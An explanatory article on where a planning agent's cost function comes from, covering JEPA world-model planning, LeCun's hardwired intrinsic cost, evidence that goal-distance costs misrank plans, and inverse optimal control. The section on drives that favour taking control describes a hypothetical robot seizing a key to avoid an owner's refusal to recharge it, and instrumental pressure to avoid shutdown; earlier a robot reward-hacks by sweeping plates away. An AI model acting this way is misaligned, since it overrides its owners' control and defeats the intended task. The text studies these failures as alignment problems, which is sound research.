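# Learning a planner's cost function from demonstrations and preferences instead of hardwiring it

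## What is a planner's cost, and why hardwire part of it?

A planning agent predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one whose predicted result is best. To compare the predictions numerically, it usually uses a cost, a function that takes a predicted future and returns one number, which the planner tries to minimize. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, usually speak of a reward instead, which is a cost with the sign reversed.

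In many recent systems the predictions come from a world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Even a very accurate world model only predicts which actions lead to the broken cup and which lead to the clean one, and doesn't rank the two outcomes. The preference for the clean cup has to come from the cost, which somebody has to supply.

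In his position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun splits the cost into a basic part, which engineers hardwire and learning may never alter, and a trainable part. He gives many examples of what the basic part should contain but no method for writing it. That part could instead be learned too, from people's demonstrations or from their judgements about which of two behaviours is better.

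### One planning cycle

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to a certain spot on a table, and its operators specify the task with a photograph of the block already in place. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns both the current camera image and the photograph into latent states, which are vectors of numbers. The encoder in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), for example, produces 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each for a single image.

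That encoder is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). Researchers train a JEPA to predict the representation of missing or future input rather than the raw input. A world model of this type predicts the next latent state, so it doesn't have to predict the wood grain of the table pixel by pixel.

The planner now draws a batch of candidate action sequences. For each one, the world model predicts the latent state after the first action, takes that prediction as its new starting point, predicts the state after the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence. Then comes the scoring. The common choice is the goal-distance cost:

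$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after the last of $H$ actions, and $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal image. The planner subtracts one vector from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, the planner ranks the candidates by this sum alone.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a latent state has only two numbers and that the goal image encodes to (4, 2). Three candidate plans might come out like this:

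| Plan | Predicted final latent state | Difference from the goal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | (5, 4) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| C | (0, 3) | (−4, 1) | 16 + 1 = 17 |

Plan A has the lowest cost of the first guesses, but the planner keeps searching for a better plan. Most of these systems use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which keeps the lowest-cost candidates, draws new ones around their average, and repeats. If CEM keeps A and B here, and the latent state responds linearly to the actions, the average of the two plans ends at (4, 2.5) with a cost of 0.25, lower than that of either A or B. Real latent spaces don't respond so simply, so CEM needs many samples and several rounds. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026), each round draws 300 candidate sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, whose mean and spread define the distribution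 for the next round.

When the search ends, the robot executes the first action of the chosen plan, takes a new camera image, and plans again. Control engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from bad predictions, since each new image replaces a predicted state with an observed one. It also takes computing time, and some researchers replan less often. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* carries out a whole plan of 25 environment steps before replanning, so a 50-step episode allows at most two plans.

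Small changes to the cost can matter a good deal. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, tested two costs with the same world model and search method on a navigation task with two rooms and a wall whose position varies. The agent reached its goal in 89% of episodes when the cost depended only on the last predicted state, and in 97% when it summed the distance to the goal over all predicted states. This is a little surprising, because the right path first leads away from the goal, and a sum penalises every step of the detour. The proposed explanation is that the sum favours efficient paths and makes the planner less sensitive to errors that build up towards the end of a prediction.

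### LeCun's cost module

A goal image describes where things should end up. It contains nothing about the motor that overheats on the way, or the person standing next to the arm. The cost in LeCun's design is meant for an agent that has to look after all of that for its whole working life. The planning cycle is the one above, except that the cost scores every predicted state and the planner minimises the total. The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

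$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), \qquad IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, the immutable part. $TC$ is the trainable cost, which LeCun also calls the critic. Each is a weighted sum of terms, one for each drive. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task.

LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as a measure of the agent's immediate "discomfort", and he draws many of his examples from animals. A robot's equivalent of pain would be a high cost when sensors register excessive force or a dangerous electrical, chemical or thermal environment. Its equivalent of hunger would be a high cost when its battery is low. A legged robot could have a term that falls when it stands up. LeCun also suggests social terms, with human company and praise lowering the cost and human pain raising it, as a rough equivalent of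 empathy. He includes curiosity because an agent that seeks out varied situations collects better training data for its world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. Some of these terms are much harder to compute than others. A thermometer reading is easy to turn into a number, but "finding their pain unpleasant" requires something that recognises pain in people, and LeCun's paper does not say where that recogniser comes from.

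In the block example, suppose plan A moves the arm across a hot plate and an intrinsic term for heat adds 4 to the plan's cost. Plan A's cost is now 6 and plan B's is still 5, so the planner selects B, even though B leaves the block further from its spot.

The intrinsic cost scores a real or predicted state only at that moment. A robot leaning too far over the edge of a table is not yet damaged, so its intrinsic cost does not reflect the damage a fall would cause. The critic predicts intrinsic cost further ahead than the world model can simulate with modest computation. During operation, a memory stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. Training adjusts the critic's parameters so that its output for an old state $s_\tau$ comes close to the intrinsic cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, by minimising $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$. Because the critic learns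 to predict the intrinsic cost, its predictions will also reflect any mistakes the engineers made in designing that cost.

The critic also holds costs for temporary subgoals, and LeCun puts costs that come from people there too. He lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: program it directly, write an objective for the agent to optimise, train the agent to copy an expert's actions, or have it infer the objective that an expert appears to be optimising. He prefers writing an objective to programming behaviour because, he argues, it takes less engineering and handles unexpected conditions better. An objective inferred from an expert becomes a submodule of the critic, so the design allows a learned cost, though not at its base. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes on the same design, also describe changes in the critic as the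 influence of culture, norms and other people.

### The argument for immutability

LeCun argues for hardwiring the base in one sentence. He writes that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" to prevent "behavioral collapse" or an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

He does not define behavioural collapse. A plausible reading is that a system able to adjust its own cost can lower it by changing the function instead of acting on the world. An agent whose cost is near zero in every state has no reason to prefer any action over another. Drift is the slower version, in which the cost keeps changing and ends up as a function nobody chose. A fixed function is an obvious remedy for both.

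How much the remedy fixes is less clear, because the terms $IC_i$ in the equations above are immutable but the configurator can change their weights $u_i$. If it halves the weight on heat in the block example, plan A has a cost of 4 and the planner chooses it again, even though no immutable term has changed. Later in the paper, LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including terms that serve as "safety guardrails", and he suggests that simple weights may suit this part of the cost better. But simple weights can still be set to zero, and the configurator that sets them is the module he calls the most mysterious in the proposal.

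The argument is about change over time, which is a separate issue from whether the cost was right in the first place. A planner can fail in several ways that are easy to confuse, and a robot that clears the dinner table illustrates four of them.

- **Drift** is change in the cost itself while the agent is learning or running. Say the robot keeps adjusting its penalty for spills to its owner's reactions. The owner gets tired of complaining, and after some months spilling costs almost nothing.
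- **Misspecification** is a mismatch between the cost the agent has and the outcome its designers want. The designers want clean dishes in the cupboard, but the cost they wrote counts the dishes still on the table. The mismatch is there before the robot has moved at all.
- **Reward hacking** is optimisation that improves the score while the intended outcome gets worse. The robot sweeps the plates onto the floor, and the count of dishes on the table drops to zero.
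- **Model exploitation** is optimisation that finds plans which look good only because the world model mispredicts. Here the cost may be perfectly correct. The world model has no data on thrown plates and predicts that one will land in the sink intact, so throwing comes out as the cheapest plan.

A misspecified cost can do little harm with a weak planner that never finds the sweeping trick, but it becomes dangerous with a strong search. Model exploitation also gets worse with more search, and probably with longer plans. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors in latent predictions can grow exponentially with the number of predicted steps, which would give a search more mistakes to find.

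Making the cost immutable keeps the spill penalty from wearing away. It does not correct the count of dishes on the table, which stays wrong for as long as it is hardwired, and LeCun does not claim in that passage that it would. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", so the design has to be right. But his list of what the proposal leaves unsolved, which ranges from training the world model to the workings of the configurator, does not include how to write the intrinsic cost.

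### Where a cost can come from

"Hardwired" tends to mean both that engineers wrote the cost and that it does not change, but a learned cost can also be fixed. Engineers can write a cost by hand and leave it unchanged, as LeCun proposes. They can also fit a cost to demonstrations or comparisons, then either freeze its parameters before the agent starts to act or let it keep learning from new feedback while the agent runs.

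LeCun's stated worry applies fully only to a cost that keeps learning. A learned cost that has been frozen cannot drift during operation any more than a handwritten one can. It can still contain errors from its training data, just as a handwritten cost can contain mistakes made by the people who wrote it. A cost that keeps learning can correct such errors, which is the reason to accept the risk of drift.

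Existing planners do not fit neatly into this scheme. The goal-distance formula is handwritten, but it measures distance in a space that an encoder learned from data. If the encoder places two very different table-tops close together, the cost will treat them as nearly the same. A goal-distance cost is therefore already partly a frozen learned cost. The same is true of an immutable intrinsic cost that takes its input from a trained perception module, because retraining the module may change the numbers the fixed function returns for the same scene.

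The usual JEPA planner has nothing like LeCun's list of drives. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) calls the Euclidean distance between latent states the "de facto planning cost" of LeWorldModel, a widely copied planner, and its relatives. In their robot study, Terver and colleagues define the whole family partly by the absence of reward prediction and long-term value estimates from training. The goal image replaces the intrinsic cost, and someone has to provide a new one for every task. Handwritten additions exist but are modest. The robot study adds a distance between joint-sensor readings, with a weight of 0.1, in some of its environments. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) allows for extra terms based on predicted geometric properties, in environments whose rules are clear enough to write down.

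This habit is practical because a goal image needs no labels or reward signal, and one world model can serve many tasks. Results are mixed, however, with the best models in the robot study succeeding in about 84% of episodes in a simulated maze and about 25% on a reaching task in the Robocasa simulator. We can't tell from these figures how much of the failure was due to the cost rather than the world model or the search, but *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) argues that latent distance may not reflect closeness to the task's goal.

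LeCun's later publications have moved somewhat towards learning the cost. In 2023, Dawid and LeCun still distinguished the design from reinforcement learning by saying that "the cost function is known", although the 2022 paper says that the cost function is learned, which is true of the critic. In February 2026, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, wrote of their library that simple distance costs may be suboptimal for complex tasks, and proposed learning task-specific costs or value functions from demonstrations or sparse rewards. They present this as future work, report no experiment on it, and do not discuss whether such a cost should stay fixed once learned.

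LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to build systems around world models. In a public statement quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI promises systems that are "controllable and safe" but does not explain where their cost functions will come from.

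## Does writing the cost by hand avoid misspecification?

Most JEPA planners use a handwritten goal-distance formula, which is easy to test. Researchers can take the plans that the planner considered, execute them in a simulator, and check whether the one with the lowest cost was the best.

### How often goal distance picks the wrong plan

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran this test on two published planners: JEPA-WM, from the robot study by Terver, Yang and colleagues, and DINO-WM, an older planner that encodes images with a frozen pretrained network. In PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball through a maze, JEPA-WM's last batch of candidates from a small search contained a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the lowest-cost plan succeeded in only 56.2%. A random pick from the same batch would have succeeded in 34.0%. Choosing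 by distance is therefore better than choosing at random, but the distance often ranks a failing plan above one that would have worked.

With the full search budget of the published planner, the lowest-cost plan succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a randomly picked one in 76.9%. This is weaker evidence against the cost than it seems, because the surviving candidates are very alike after thirty rounds of CEM, and the distance has already helped by steering the earlier rounds. Replanning from new images then raised success to 91.0%, so a planner can have a good success rate even when its cost is poor.

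A bad ranking could also come from the world model. To separate the two causes, Zhang and Li encoded the image of where each candidate actually ended up and measured the distance from there, which removes prediction error. They scored the choices on a scale where 0 means always finding the best candidate and 1 means doing no better than chance. On PointMaze, JEPA-WM's score improved from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, it only improved from 0.58 to 0.53, so even perfect prediction would hardly have helped. The cost was computed as designed and still ranked the outcomes wrongly, which shows that a handwritten cost can be misspecified too.

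### Information that barely affects the distance

A latent state can encode the variable that matters for a task, yet that variable can have almost no effect on a cost based on squared distance. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, one that tracks the position of the robot's arm and ranges from −10 to 10, and one that tracks the angle of the block and ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A decoder can recover the angle perfectly by multiplying the second number by a constant. But turning the block through its whole range adds at most 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared distance, while moving the arm from 3 to 5 adds 4. If the task is to turn the block, a planner with this cost will mostly correct the arm's position.

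Hu and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its "metric leverage", and prove that it equals twice the variance of the encoder's output in that direction. They then measured the Spearman rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the quantities that matter for the task, such as the block's position and angle. This correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. LeWorldModel scored 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on a task with a cube, even though simple decoders could recover most of the task state from its latent states.

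The proposed remedy, SCALE, changes how the encoder is trained. At each step it samples many pairs of images and computes two squared distances for each pair, one between the latent states and one between the true task states from the simulator. It then adds a loss of $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of distances. The loss is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated.

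The planner and its cost formula do not change. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained another version, Aux, on the same simulator data, but only to make the task state easy to decode. The table gives the rank correlations of the two older planners and the success rates of all four, averaged over five search budgets with a refined form of CEM.

| Task | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel | Rank correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, Aux | Success, DINO-WM |
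|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 92.7% | 83.3% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.7% | 90.4% |

SCALE beats LeWorldModel on every task, though the gains are modest except on Two-Room. It beats Aux on four of the five tasks, which supports the claim that decodable information is not enough. *Supervise What Decides Success* reports a similar result on a block-stacking task. Training the latent state to encode the position of the robot's hand cut the decoding error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, well inside the 2 cm tolerance, but the success rate did not change significantly. It rose by about five points only when the training also covered the stacked object.

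A higher correlation in the table doesn't always mean a higher success rate. On Push-T, DINO-WM's distance is far better aligned than LeWorldModel's, yet DINO-WM succeeds less often, probably because its prediction errors there are about eight times as large. SCALE also depends on someone choosing which quantities count as the task state. Hu and colleagues left out velocities and redundant coordinates based on what they call a simple human prior. If that choice is wrong for a task, SCALE will align the distance with the wrong quantities.

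### Getting the order right

A planner doesn't need a cost that is numerically correct, because CEM only uses the order of the candidates. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, build their definition on this. A latent cost is decision-metric aligned if, for any two plans $a$ and $b$,

$$c_{lat}(a) < c_{lat}(b) \iff c_{real}(a) < c_{real}(b)$$

where $c_{real}$ is the cost measured on the real outcome. They also derive a condition under which the order is safe. Say the predictions are perfect, but the encoder stretches some differences between states twice as much as others. The latent order is then guaranteed to be right only when one plan's real cost is more than twice the other's. CEM works against this condition, since every round leaves candidates that are closer together.

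For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the rank correlation between latent and real cost was 0.40 among the first random candidates, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final ones. Like the near-random final choices that Zhang and Li found, this decline suggests that goal distance is reasonably good at guiding the search to the right region but poor at choosing among the final candidates.

Wang and colleagues' model, DA-LeWM, adds two prediction tasks to LeWorldModel's training. One small network predicts the action from two consecutive latent states. Another predicts a demonstrator's next action from the current latent state and the latent state of the goal. The planner uses neither network, and its cost is still just the distance to the goal. After one pass through the training data, DA-LeWM succeeded in 92.7% of Push-T episodes, compared with 49.3% for LeWorldModel.

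Much of that gap comes from faster learning. After ten passes, DA-LeWM reached 98.7%, against a published 96% for LeWorldModel, with gains of 1 to 9 points on three other tasks. The alignment measure doesn't fully explain the gain. The first exercise alone raised the rank correlation on random plans from 0.28 to 0.42, but raised success only to 64.0%. Both exercises together gave a similar correlation, 0.41, but 92.7% success. Among the final candidates, the correlation stayed near zero for every version. Wang and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

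These repairs all keep the handwritten formula and use data to change the space in which it measures distance. SCALE uses simulator states, DA-LeWM uses demonstrated actions, and *D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the outcomes of executed plans. Even a repair that leaves the encoder unchanged needs some fitting. Jang and Ryoo (2026) argue in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* that the regulariser which keeps LeWorldModel's latent states from collapsing also fills unused directions with noise, which then counts towards the goal distance. They fit one matrix to recorded trajectories, use it to find the most predictable directions, and measure distance only along those. This raised success by up to 54.7 points in two-dimensional navigation with a long planning horizon, but did little for pushing or reaching.

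### Drives that favour taking control

Steven Byrnes (2023), who works full time on how to write drives like LeCun's safely, raises a different objection to them. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that several, notably hunger, pain and curiosity, would work against the people in charge of the agent.

Suppose a robot's cost function includes hunger, a term that adds 10 to a plan's cost if the battery runs out. If the world model predicts a one-in-five chance that the owner will refuse to recharge the robot, waiting for the owner has an expected cost of 2. Taking the key to the charging room has a cost of 0, so the planner chooses to take the key. The hunger term measures the battery correctly, but the cost function includes nothing about the owner's right to decide when the robot runs.

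A robot with a drive to avoid pain has a reason to control its situation if people might hurt it or fail to protect it. A curious robot has the same reason if people might leave it with nothing new to explore. In both cases, control helps the robot satisfy its drive, whatever that drive is about. Writers on AI safety call this instrumental convergence.

Byrnes doubts that removing the three drives would work. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and an agent that wanted to design a better solar cell would still have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

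Byrnes argues that treating machines well wouldn't reliably make them kind if their only drives were ones like hunger, pain and curiosity. Many people with those drives make excellent colleagues, but people also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. Sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, he writes, and kind treatment doesn't reliably make them kind. They may cooperate while it benefits them and stop when the situation changes.

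LeCun does list social drives, so the disagreement comes down to whether anyone can write them and whether they would win. In the example, a term that adds 3 for overriding the owner would make waiting the cheaper plan, and one that adds 1 would not. Byrnes allows that social terms might outweigh the others, but he sees no strong reason to expect it, and he thinks nobody yet knows what code would produce them. (A frozen classifier of human joy and pain is his guess at what LeCun has in mind, and he expects the agent to find ways of fooling it.)

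His case rests on reasoning, and no experiment with current latent planners could settle it. The plans in Zhang and Li's tests cover 30 steps of pushing blocks and crossing mazes, and there is no owner for the agent to predict. But the objection gets stronger the further ahead an agent can foresee costs, which is what LeCun's critic is meant to do. The objection shows that each term can be accurate on its own while the sum still favours a plan the designers would hate, though it doesn't show that every handwritten set of drives must fail.

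### A fixed function with a changing input

Hardwired drives also have an interface problem. An engineer can fix a drive's function permanently but can't determine in advance what its inputs will mean. In LeCun's design, for example, the heat term must estimate heat from a latent state to score a predicted future, and the encoder that produces latent states is still learning.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give the clearest account of which costs avoid misspecification. LeJEPA trains a JEPA by pulling the representations of related observations together while keeping the overall distribution of latent states close to a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. They prove that if the world's true variables $z$ are independent Gaussians that evolve in a simple way, the best possible encoder recovers them as $\hat z = Qz$, where $Q$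 is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Training cannot determine which rotation, because rotating the latent Gaussian leaves it unchanged.

Their planning theorem covers costs that don't depend on the rotation. If

$$\ell(Rz, a) = \ell(z, a) \quad \text{for every rotation or reflection } R$$

and the same holds for the cost of the final state, then planning with the learned latent states gives the same plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true variables. Goal distance qualifies as long as the goal passes through the same encoder, since turning two points together leaves the distance between them unchanged. A heat term does not qualify.

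A world with two true variables, position and heat, shows why. An engineer who wants to penalise heat writes the penalty as the square of the second number. One plan ends on a hot plate at (0, 3), and another ends somewhere cool at (3, 0). The goal is (4, 1). Suppose training happens to produce an encoder that rotates everything by 90 degrees, so that (position, heat) becomes (−heat, position).

| | True variables | Learned latent state | Intended heat cost | Heat cost as computed | Squared distance to goal |
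|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot plan | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Cool plan | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Goal | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | | | |

The distances to the goal are the same in both coordinate systems, as the theorem implies. The heat term now penalises position, and it favours the hot plate. If the encoder had rotated the coordinates by 45 degrees, the second coordinate would have mixed position and heat, and both plans would have had a heat cost of 4.5.

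Klindt and colleagues note that a quadratic cost written in learned coordinates "silently corresponds" to a different quadratic cost on the true variables. Oddly, they list it among the costs that the theorem covers. The planner does correctly solve some problem in the true world, but it may not be the problem the engineer intended. Elsewhere they state more carefully that the encoder, transition model and cost must be consistent with one another in the learned coordinates.

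A pure rotation is also the best case. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a two-jointed arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear map between the angles and the latent state explained up to 95% of the variance. When they instead used recorded trajectories of a trained controller, the angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latent state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) adds that the theory behind LeJEPA does not establish that a model recovers the effects of actions. So in practice, heat may be spread over many numbers in a way that no rotation describes.

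A designer can fix part of the latent state's meaning in advance. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, builds an encoder in which rotating the physical scene applies a known rotation to the latent state. This determines how the latent state responds to orientation, but not which combination of its numbers represents heat. Freezing the encoder keeps the meaning from changing, but someone still has to find how the latent state represents heat, and that representation may be coarse. *Supervise What Decides Success* tested three frozen encoders and could not recover the position of a robot's hand from any of them to within the 2 cm tolerance. A thermometer wired directly to the cost bypasses the encoder, but it measures only the present temperature, and a planner has to score predicted future states.

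The usual solution is to fit a readout from the latent state to heat. In the example, the engineer assumes that heat is $w_1 \hat z_1 + w_2 \hat z_2$ and takes two thermometer readings. The latent state (−3, 0) goes with a heat of 3, so $w_1 = -1$, and (0, 3) goes with a heat of 0, so $w_2 = 0$. The squared penalty can then stay as the engineer wrote it. A LeWorldModel latent state has 192 numbers, so the engineer would need many more readings and perhaps a small neural network. No instrument measures "human pain", so that readout would have to be fitted to people's judgements. Each time the encoder changes, the old weights may give something other than heat. LeCun's rule of immutability can therefore preserve the squared penalty, but it can't keep the two weights accurate unless the encoder stops learning too.

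## How does inverse optimal control recover a cost from demonstrations?

An engineer who has fitted a readout for heat must still decide how much heat justifies a detour. People who are good at a task make such trade-offs whenever they act, often without being able to quantify them. Inverse optimal control uses their behaviour to infer a cost function under which that behaviour is optimal.

A small example shows what this can and can't recover. An object sits at position $x$, the goal is at 0, and a push $u$ moves the object to $x' = x + u$. The cost penalises the remaining distance and the effort:

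$$C(u) = q(x+u)^2 + r u^2$$

The best push is where the derivative, $2q(x+u) + 2ru$, equals zero, so

$$u^* = -\frac{qx}{q+r}$$

Suppose an expert at $x = 4$ chooses $u = -3$. Then $3(q+r) = 4q$, so $q/r = 3$. This one observation is enough to infer that the expert weighs squared distance three times as heavily as squared effort, but not to find the overall scale of the cost. Since $(q, r) = (3, 1)$ and $(300, 100)$ give the same optimal push from every position, watching the expert for longer wouldn't determine the scale.

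A planner that uses only this cost doesn't need to know its scale. The scale matters when the cost is combined with other terms, as in LeCun's design, which adds an objective inferred from an expert to the hardwired drives. Suppose the planner can push by −3, which leaves the object on a hot plate, or by −2, which doesn't, and a hardwired heat term adds 5 for the hot plate. With weights (3, 1), the two pushes cost 12 + 5 = 17 and 16, so the planner avoids the plate. With weights (6, 2), they cost 24 + 5 = 29 and 32, so the planner leaves the object on the plate. Both pairs of weights fit the demonstration equally well, so someone still has to decide how much the learned cost should count against the heat term.

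### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers studied this problem long before robots learned from video. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control law, a rule that turns the current state into an action, and looked for all the costs that make it optimal. He solved the problem completely for the case where the system and the control law are linear and don't change over time, every state variable can be measured, the cost is quadratic with constant coefficients, and there is only one control variable. The pushing example is a toy version of this.

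Some control laws fail the test. If $q$ and $r$ are both positive, $q/(q+r)$ lies between 0 and 1, so the best push never overshoots the goal. An expert who pushes by −5 from $x = 4$ does overshoot, so no cost of this form makes that push optimal. But if we set $q = r = 1$ and add the term $3xu$ to the cost, a push of −5 becomes optimal. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved more generally that whenever the action is a linear function of the current state, some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control makes it optimal.

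If the family of allowed costs is flexible enough, saying that an expert is optimal for one of them means very little. Much of what we seem to learn about the expert from a recovered cost depends on which costs the designer ruled out beforehand.

### From rewards to feature matching

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the problem to Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states and each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. They worked with rewards. Let $R$ list the reward of every state, let $P_E$ hold the transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and let $P_a$ hold those under some other action $a$. The value of each state is the total reward an agent would collect from there by acting like the expert, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. In matrix form, this is $V = (I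 - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R$. The expert is optimal exactly when

$$(P_E - P_a)\,V \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

That is, no other action leads on average to more valuable states. Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies this condition. Ng and Russell therefore look for a reward that separates the expert's action as clearly as possible from the alternatives:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a \neq a_E} \big[(P_E - P_a)V\big]_s - \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } (P_E - P_a)V \ge 0 \text{ and } |R_s| \le R_{max}$$

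The sum adds up, over all states, the difference in value between the expert's action $a_E$ and the next best action. The $\lambda$ term penalises large rewards, and the cap $R_{max}$ stops the difference from growing without limit. This is a linear programme, so it can be solved efficiently.

At a single fork in the road where the expert turns left, with a cap of 1 and no discounting, the programme maximises $R_{left} - R_{right} - \lambda(|R_{left}| + |R_{right}|)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the solution is 1 for left and −1 for right, but if $\lambda$ is above 1, both rewards are 0, which is the empty solution again. The demonstration only shows that left is at least as good as right, and the size of the difference comes from the cap and $\lambda$. Ng and Russell call such criteria heuristics.

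Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped trying to guarantee the right reward and aimed for equally good behaviour instead. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For driving, the features might record collisions and the current lane. The feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) are the discounted totals of each feature that it accumulates on average:

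$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If a policy's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its value is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any weights of length at most 1, including the unknown true ones. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$:

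$$\max_{t,\, w} \; t \quad \text{with } w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu(\pi_j) + t \text{ for every earlier policy } \pi_j, \quad \lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$$

It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds the policy to the list and solves the problem again, repeating until the margin falls below $\epsilon$.

Suppose the expert has 0 collisions and spends 6 minutes in the right lane, while a random first policy has 2 collisions and spends 3 minutes there. The largest margin comes from weights proportional to (−2, 3), which penalize collisions and reward time in the right lane. The best policy for these weights might spend 9 minutes in the right lane and hit one car. It scores −2 + 27 = 25, against 18 for the expert, so the weights are wrong. The next weights are proportional to (−6, −1), which give the expert −6 and both other policies −15. The right lane now has a slightly negative weight,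 although nothing suggests that the expert dislikes it, because the weights only have to separate the expert from the policies found so far.

In the main experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car on a highway for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies imitated all five. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the destructive one. The weights for the destructive style also favoured the middle and right lanes, where the demonstrator had spent over 90% of the time, though the style's only goal was to hit cars. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to measure success against and selected each policy by inspection.

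Their guarantee covers the policy but not the weights. That is enough for driving on the same highway, but a latent planner needs a cost that also works in new situations. There, weights that only separated the expert from a few bad drivers may lead it to choose odd actions.

### Passing gradients through the planner

Both parts of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm are optimisations. An inner loop plans under the current cost, and an outer loop changes the cost after looking at the result. Researchers call such a nested problem bilevel. If $\psi$ stands for the parameters of the cost, it can be written as

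$$\min_\psi \; L\big(\tau^*(\psi), \tau_{demo}\big), \quad \text{where } \tau^*(\psi) \text{ is the lowest-cost plan under } C_\psi$$

and $L$ measures how far the plan is from the demonstration. A gradient method needs to know how the plan would change if the cost changed slightly. In the pushing example, let $r = 1$ and start from $q = 1$. The planner pushes by −2, while the expert pushed by −3. Raising $q$ to 1.1 changes the push to about −2.10, which is closer to the expert's, so the outer loop raises $q$. It continues until $q = 3$.

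Implicit differentiation is one way to compute this change. The planner stops where the slope of the cost, $2q(x+u) + 2u$, is zero. If $q$ changes, $u$ must change to keep the slope at zero, so $du/dq = -(x+u)/(q+1)$, which is −1 at the starting point. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (2026) applies this method to planners with constraints by differentiating the conditions that hold at a constrained optimum. The method works only if a certain matrix of derivatives is invertible.

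The alternative is unrolling, which records every step of the planner's gradient descent and applies the chain rule back through them. This is easy to program, but stopping the descent early changes the recovered cost. Suppose the planner starts at $u = 0$ and takes a single step of size 0.1. Its push is then $-0.8q$, which matches the expert's at $q = 3.75$ instead of 3. With a step size of 0.01, the match comes at $q = 37.5$. A planner that searched all the way to the minimum of that second cost would push by −3.90 instead of the expert's −3, so the learned cost reproduces the expert's action only in the planner used to fit it.

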